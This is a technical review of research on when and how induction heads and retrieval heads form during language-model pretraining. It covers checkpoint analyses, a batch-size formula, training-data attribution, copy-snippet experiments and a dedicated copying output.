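Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined public checkpoints of three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it activates about 1 billion for each token.

The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 mostly random tokens. In each sequence, a pair of tokens A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end. A head counted as an induction head if its attention from the final A to B was at least 50 times the baseline for other positions, or roughly a sixth to a fifth of its total attention. The test measured matching but did not check whether the head copied B.

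| Model | Total training tokens | First checkpoint with induction | Induction heads then | Induction heads at the end | In both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6 billion | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 10 billion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

The overlap is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The early head counts can be calculated from the overlaps and the other figures in the paper. The paper isn't entirely consistent about OLMo, since it also reports that two of the three final heads had passed the test by 10 billion tokens.

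These dates are upper limits on when the heads formed. In Pythia, the head that was strongest at the end of training scored 4 times the baseline at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion, with no checkpoint in between. The head could easily have formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as in the 2022 study. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads, so they may have formed much earlier. The table is therefore not evidence that induction took longer to learn in OLMoE than in Pythia.

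The Pythia head showed an earlier sign of change. Xu measured how many independent directions its output used across the test sequences. This number rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, before the head gave any special attention to the right token. It is not a very specific warning signal, because heads with other functions also reach high values.

### Heads that take over from one another

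Pythia and OLMoE each lost three of their five original induction heads and later gained others, while OLMo only gained heads. The turnover also affected heads far from the threshold. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens scored 165 and 156 times the baseline but fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another head rose from 25 to 165. With any threshold from 30 to 100, the first and final circuits overlapped by only 0.2 to 0.5.

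Xu then deleted the heads that had lost their induction pattern. In Pythia, all three had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. Deleting them after 6 billion tokens of training reduced accuracy on the test by about 10 percentage points, but deleting them at the end of training made no real difference. In OLMoE, one former induction head had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and deleting it still reduced accuracy by 3 points. The textbook circuit doesn't include a head of this kind, but the alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2 does include one.

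The finished models were only 4 to 5% accurate on the test used for these deletion results. Pythia and OLMoE must have been at least 10% accurate when the circuits first appeared, because deleting heads then lowered accuracy by 10 points. Xu describes the ability as stable and only its implementation as changing, but on this test the ability itself seems to have declined.

Other studies have found that heads change roles. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reported that heads joined and left circuits in Pythia models, and examined whether the underlying algorithm stayed the same. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that specialised heads often took on more general roles and were replaced by new specialised heads. Yin and Steinhardt observed many induction heads turning into function-vector heads, but never the reverse. They suggest that induction may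 help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Xu didn't test for function-vector heads. Random tokens contain no task to infer, so such a head might attend to the first token and look like an attention sink. A head that no longer contributes to induction may therefore still be useful on ordinary prompts.

### Why tracing final heads backwards can mislead

Researchers often study how a circuit develops by identifying its heads in the finished model and tracing them back through the checkpoints. In OLMoE, this method would find only two of the five original induction heads and miss the two strongest. A researcher might conclude that induction developed slowly as the surviving heads improved, when other heads were already performing induction. The curves of Hoogland and colleagues have the same limitation, since they highlight the heads in the final circuit.

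Measuring every head at every checkpoint avoids this mistake, but it misses part of the circuit if the test checks only for attention to the token after a match. One OLMoE head always attended to earlier copies of the current token and never passed Xu's induction test, yet deleting it caused a 3.2-point drop.

Working forwards from an early checkpoint has the opposite problem. Two thirds of the final induction heads had appeared within the first 0.3 to 2% of training, so a researcher could find most of them with little compute. But that checkpoint may also contain equally strong heads that will later disappear, and the researcher can't tell from their attention patterns which ones will last.

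### The late rise of retrieval heads

Retrieval heads find information far back in a long text when an answer depends on it. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random passphrase in passages from books and asked the model for it. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase in more than 10% of trials.

Bayram examined 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from 84 to 3,859 billion training tokens. The model had about 100 retrieval heads until roughly 2,014 billion tokens. The number then rose abruptly by a factor of about 3.5 and mostly stayed between 300 and 449. This rise came after about 200 times as many tokens as OLMo 1B took to form its first induction heads, so a model can keep reorganising its attention long after the induction phase change.

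Retrieval heads and induction heads may overlap. The question repeats the words "secret passphrase", which come shortly before the answer in the text, so ordinary induction could help find the answer. But retrieval heads need not depend on such repetition, and Bayram does not claim that they are induction heads.

The rise also may not mark the start of the ability to retrieve. In a separate test of the finished model, Bayram found 87 retrieval heads. Deleting them reduced the model's recall of passphrases from 100% to zero, while deleting 87 random heads had no effect. A model with 100 such heads might therefore already retrieve well. The finished model's count is also oddly low, given counts of 300 or more late in the first stage of pretraining. Bayram notes that the count depends on the threshold and the length of the text, so different test settings might explain part of the gap.

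### Gaps between checkpoints and between runs

"Abrupt" means something different in each of these studies because their checkpoints are spaced differently. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had checkpoints about every 50 million tokens, while those of OLMo-2 were on average 86 billion tokens apart. The phase change that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 would fit into one such gap more than 30 times. In OLMo 1B, the share of attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, but a steady rise over that interval would look the same as a sudden jump.

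The number of induction heads depends just as much on the definition. Xu counted three in the finished Pythia model using a threshold of 50, and 33 using a threshold of about 2, a level that random fluctuations rarely exceed. A head that improves steadily can also seem to appear suddenly when it crosses the threshold.

Few of these models have independent repeats. Xu and Bayram each studied a single training run per model, so their results could partly reflect the random seed. The timing seems repeatable for very small models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every run of Pythia-14M. Nobody has made the same comparison for the larger models here, and similar timing would not guarantee that the same heads take on the same roles.

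When models differ in both training text and architecture, as Pythia and OLMoE do, comparing finished runs also cannot separate the effects of the two. Separating them requires training new models on controlled text, as Aoyama and colleagues did.

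## Experiments that change a language model's text or architecture

Researchers can train new models to vary one property of the text or architecture while keeping the rest the same. Aoyama and colleagues first varied the batch size, the number of sequences a model processes before each weight update, and the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, and added six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They defined the emergence of induction heads as the point where the best head's prefix-matching score started to rise.

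### A formula for when induction heads emerge

For batch size $B$ and context size $C$, induction heads emerge after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. Multiplying by $BC$ gives the number of training tokens:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2,170 | 71 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 60 million |
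| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens, because an update on twice as much text is less than twice as useful. The last row agrees with Xu's observations of Pythia 1B, in which the head that later became the strongest was only starting to form at 1.1 billion tokens.

The formula leaves out model size because it had no detectable effect. Given the statistical uncertainty, though, a model ten times larger could need anywhere from about a quarter fewer updates to a third more. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, because Aoyama and colleagues used the same one for every model they trained.

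Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both numbers include the product of batch size and context size. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula accounted for 77 to 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

The formula works less well for large batches. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 should reduce the number of updates by 40%, but the average reduction over three random seeds was about 16%. Very long contexts may delay induction. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this in one series of runs and suggest that the right token becomes harder to find among many others. On synthetic recall tasks, longer contexts had delayed induction throughout. In ordinary text, a longer context also provides more tokens per update and more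 repeated pairs, which could hide the delay until both benefits level off.

Forming induction heads earlier didn't always produce a better model. In training runs of one billion tokens with a context of 1,024 tokens, larger batches produced induction heads after fewer updates, but a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss.

### Frequency and reliability of repeated pairs

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context size, Aoyama and colleagues selected passages so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated token pair. A larger share made induction heads develop faster once they began to form, but had no clear effect on when they began. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

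They then defined two more precise quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token is also the same as before. Take the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E is again followed by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

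Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of web pages, set the frequency and reliability in the second half of each sequence, and trained a separate two-layer model on each of 60 combinations. Lowering either value far enough prevented induction heads from forming, but reliability mattered more. The heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 but not when the two values were swapped, even though 3% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a model that copies the earlier continuation is wrong nine times out of ten.

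They fitted a curve to the results. The best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5 when

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.1 this requires a reliability of 0.37, and at 0.5 a reliability of 0.20.

The curve does not directly apply to natural text. In the web text used for the first experiments, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. According to the curve, induction heads would need a reliability of about 0.30 to form, yet they did form in models trained on such sequences. One possible reason is that the artificial text gave every token the same chance of repeating its earlier continuation. In real text, a surname may follow the same first name nearly every time, while the word after "the" keeps changing, so the average can be low even when some tokens have very reliable continuations.

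Repetition alone did not produce induction heads, at least by the attention-based measure. In an experiment with synthetic transition matrices, no head reached a high prefix-matching score when the process chose each token independently of the one before, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some of these models still scored well on copying and on completing repeated pairs, and Aoyama and colleagues could not explain why. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when token frequencies followed Zipf's law and tokens fell into categories whose members had similar successors.

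### Tracing a head back to its training samples

Developers trained the Pythia models on the Pile, which is more repetitive than ordinary web text, with an average reliability of 0.35 in sequences of 64 tokens. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the individual training samples that contribute most to the Pythia models' induction heads.

They used influence functions, which estimate how a measured quantity would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample $z$, the influence is

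$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample, $f$ measures how well a chosen head performs induction, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. All derivatives are with respect to that head's weights alone. To obtain $f$, Chen and colleagues gave the model repeated random tokens and added up how much the head's output directly raised the logits of the correct next tokens.

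Suppose the head had a single weight. If increasing it by one unit lowers the loss on a sample by 0.2 and raises $f$ by 0.5, and the curvature is 2, the influence is $0.2 \times 0.5 / 2 = 0.05$. The influence is positive because learning from the sample increases the weight, which also improves induction.

The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of its training loss, which it is not while a head is still forming. Chen and colleagues also approximated $H$, because calculating it exactly would take too much computation. They therefore tested the estimates by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored every sample from the period when the head formed and selected roughly the top 10%.

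Removing these samples' contributions to the gradient made the induction head form later or more weakly, while inserting extra copies of the samples made it form sooner. Removing or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way to samples chosen for them. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without these changes, so the selected samples mainly affected the speed of learning.

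Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files with the same tags around changing data, LaTeX formulas, program code, database rows and meaningless strings of a few repeated characters. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top samples also included alphabetical word lists and tables of months and numbers. Chen and colleagues did not retrain these larger models, so they did not directly test those samples' effects.

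Repeated pairs explain only part of the selected samples' influence. One control inserted text that matched these samples in repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and subject area, but this text had a weaker effect. Samples chosen by a measure of attention alone also worked less well than samples chosen by the head's effect on the correct logits. This suggests that some samples matter because they help the head learn copying as well as matching.

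Samples selected for one induction head also affected the others in the same model. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract templates from 2,000 influential samples and write programs that generated artificial text from those templates. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16% at the end of the period studied.

The interventions also changed in-context learning, which improved when the induction head formed sooner and worsened when it formed later, on a measure close to the one Olsson and colleagues used. Like the smeared-key experiment, this evidence comes from changing how the circuit forms. But repetitive text could also teach a model other ways of using the context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible.

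### An abrupt rise from evenly spread samples

Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 updates and found influential samples spread evenly across them, so the sudden appearance of an induction head did not seem to follow an unusual run of helpful text. In the 14-million-parameter model, they replaced the influential samples from updates 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later intervals. All these replacements worked better than random ones.

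In another run, they masked the gradients of a random 95% of samples while the head was forming, and its induction score still rose. Random masking leaves the average direction of the gradient unchanged and mainly makes it noisier, so the model can still learn the same rule from the remaining samples. The result is less surprising given the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which implies that a batch 20 times smaller needs only about three times as many updates.

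Chen and colleagues conclude that the head forms through steady accumulation and that influential samples speed this up. This is consistent with theories that explain plateaus without any change in the data. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the transition comes once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. That number cannot be the same for all training runs, since Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches require more tokens.

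Chen and colleagues analysed only part of training. For the 14-million-parameter model, this was updates 1,000 to 1,999, less than 1% of Pythia's full training. The even spread they found is also expected when training text arrives in random order. The result rules out a sudden burst of special samples as the cause of the transition in these models, but order could still matter in a curriculum that presents some kinds of text first.

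The timing also casts some doubt on the claim that model size doesn't matter. In the 14-million-parameter model, the induction score rose between about 1,200 and 2,000 updates, but the formula predicts a start at about 390. This model is smaller than any in Aoyama and colleagues' fit. The periods that Chen and colleagues chose for the three larger models end progressively sooner, at about 1,200, 1,000 and 800 updates, so size may matter among very small models.

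### Stronger induction signals and reliance on the heads

A higher induction score does not show that a model depends more on its induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by adding artificial snippets to the Pile. In the first version, each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens again. The second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and the third mixed the two. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

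The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and each size was trained with three random seeds. Models of the same size received the same number of updates with or without snippets, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

The snippets did not strengthen induction at every model size. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared two or three layers closer to the input with the snippets than without them. Sabry and Belz call such heads "earlier", which refers to depth rather than training time, since they measured only finished models. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger induction heads, and they were closer to the input. This contradicts the abstract, which says the snippets reliably increase induction activity.

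The snippets also did not consistently improve few-shot learning. Average scores on standard benchmarks were almost the same with and without them. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model was clearly better on simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. Natural-text models also predicted ordinary text better at every size. The largest one had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 14.1, against 14.9 for the largest model trained with snippets.

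To measure reliance, Sabry and Belz deleted the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and compared the result with deleting the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the simpler tasks, first for induction heads and then for random heads:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
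| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With same-order snippets | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both kinds of snippet | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every model size, deleting induction heads did the most damage to the model trained on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a more concentrated circuit that the model depends on, while snippets produce more redundant heads. If they are right, adding copy exercises can make induction easier to detect without making it more useful.

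The ablations support that conclusion only weakly. Deleting random heads improved one score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. If we subtract the effect of random deletions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on natural text lost 10.4 points, and the model with same-order snippets lost 14.1.

The choice of heads also complicates the comparison. No layer had more than 24 heads, so "the top 2%" meant one head per layer, whether or not that layer had a real induction head. In the largest models, only 12 of the 30 selected heads had positive induction scores after training on natural text, and only 6 after training with same-order snippets. The natural-text model's performance may have dropped more because it lost more induction heads. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that training on artificial copying makes a model rely more on induction.

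These results are compatible with the faster learning that Chen and colleagues observed. They added samples that came from natural text or imitated its structure, and mainly measured how soon a head formed. Sabry and Belz used random tokens and measured the finished models. They also note that having less natural text could explain part of the poorer performance.

### A dedicated output for copying

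In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) changed the architecture instead of the text. In addition to the ordinary output, which scores every token in the vocabulary, their models have a second one that assigns probabilities to earlier positions. Adding up the probabilities of all positions that hold the same token gives $p_{\text{copy}}$, the probability of copying that token. The final prediction is

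$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s).$$

The ordinary output supplies $c$, which controls whether to copy, and the copying output supplies $s$, which reduces copying when no earlier token is suitable. If $c = 0.8$ and $s = 0.25$, the weight on copying is $\lambda = 0.6$. A token with probability 0.1 from the vocabulary and 0.9 from copying then has a combined probability of $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. The model has to learn when and what to copy from the usual next-token loss alone.

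Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to the right token. At a total length of 128 tokens, the layers below the outputs had 4 induction heads in models with the copying output and 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the copying output still copied better. With full attention, they predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

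Godey and Artzi propose an explanation based on how much of the gradient each output preserves. The output layer scores tens of thousands of tokens but passes the gradient back through a much smaller residual vector. In a 135-million-parameter model, this step lost more than 99% of the gradient's size. The copying output, which chooses among the far fewer positions in the context, preserved up to 85% of its gradient early in a sequence.

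Their most direct test of copying used sequences that repeat a single random symbol. Matching is unnecessary because every earlier position holds the right answer. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary 135-million-parameter model was only 34% accurate, while a model with the copying output solved the task at every vocabulary size. This supports Singh and colleagues' conjecture that a large vocabulary makes copying harder to learn, although the task is much simpler than language.

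Two further experiments point to the output layer. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying output's gradient from reaching the backbone, most of the benefit disappeared. The copying output also did not improve models that read individual bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 symbols is smaller than the number of dimensions in the residual vector.

The lower number of induction heads suggests that ordinary models use several heads for work that a dedicated output can do more efficiently. It does not prove that learning to copy delays induction in ordinary training, because the copying output has its own queries and keys and can take over matching as well as copying. Some of the 13 to 15 heads in ordinary models may also be redundant, as in the small models of Singh and colleagues. The models with the copying output also predicted better even where they did not copy, so part of the improvement may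 come from a stronger training signal.

The head counts also come from finished models, so they don't show when the heads formed. To test whether copying delays induction, researchers would need to follow both kinds of model through early training and separate the two jobs of the copying output. For example, they could let an ordinary induction head choose the position and use the copying output only to turn the token there into a prediction. If induction then appeared sooner, and the advantage grew with vocabulary size, copying would be the likely cause of the delay.
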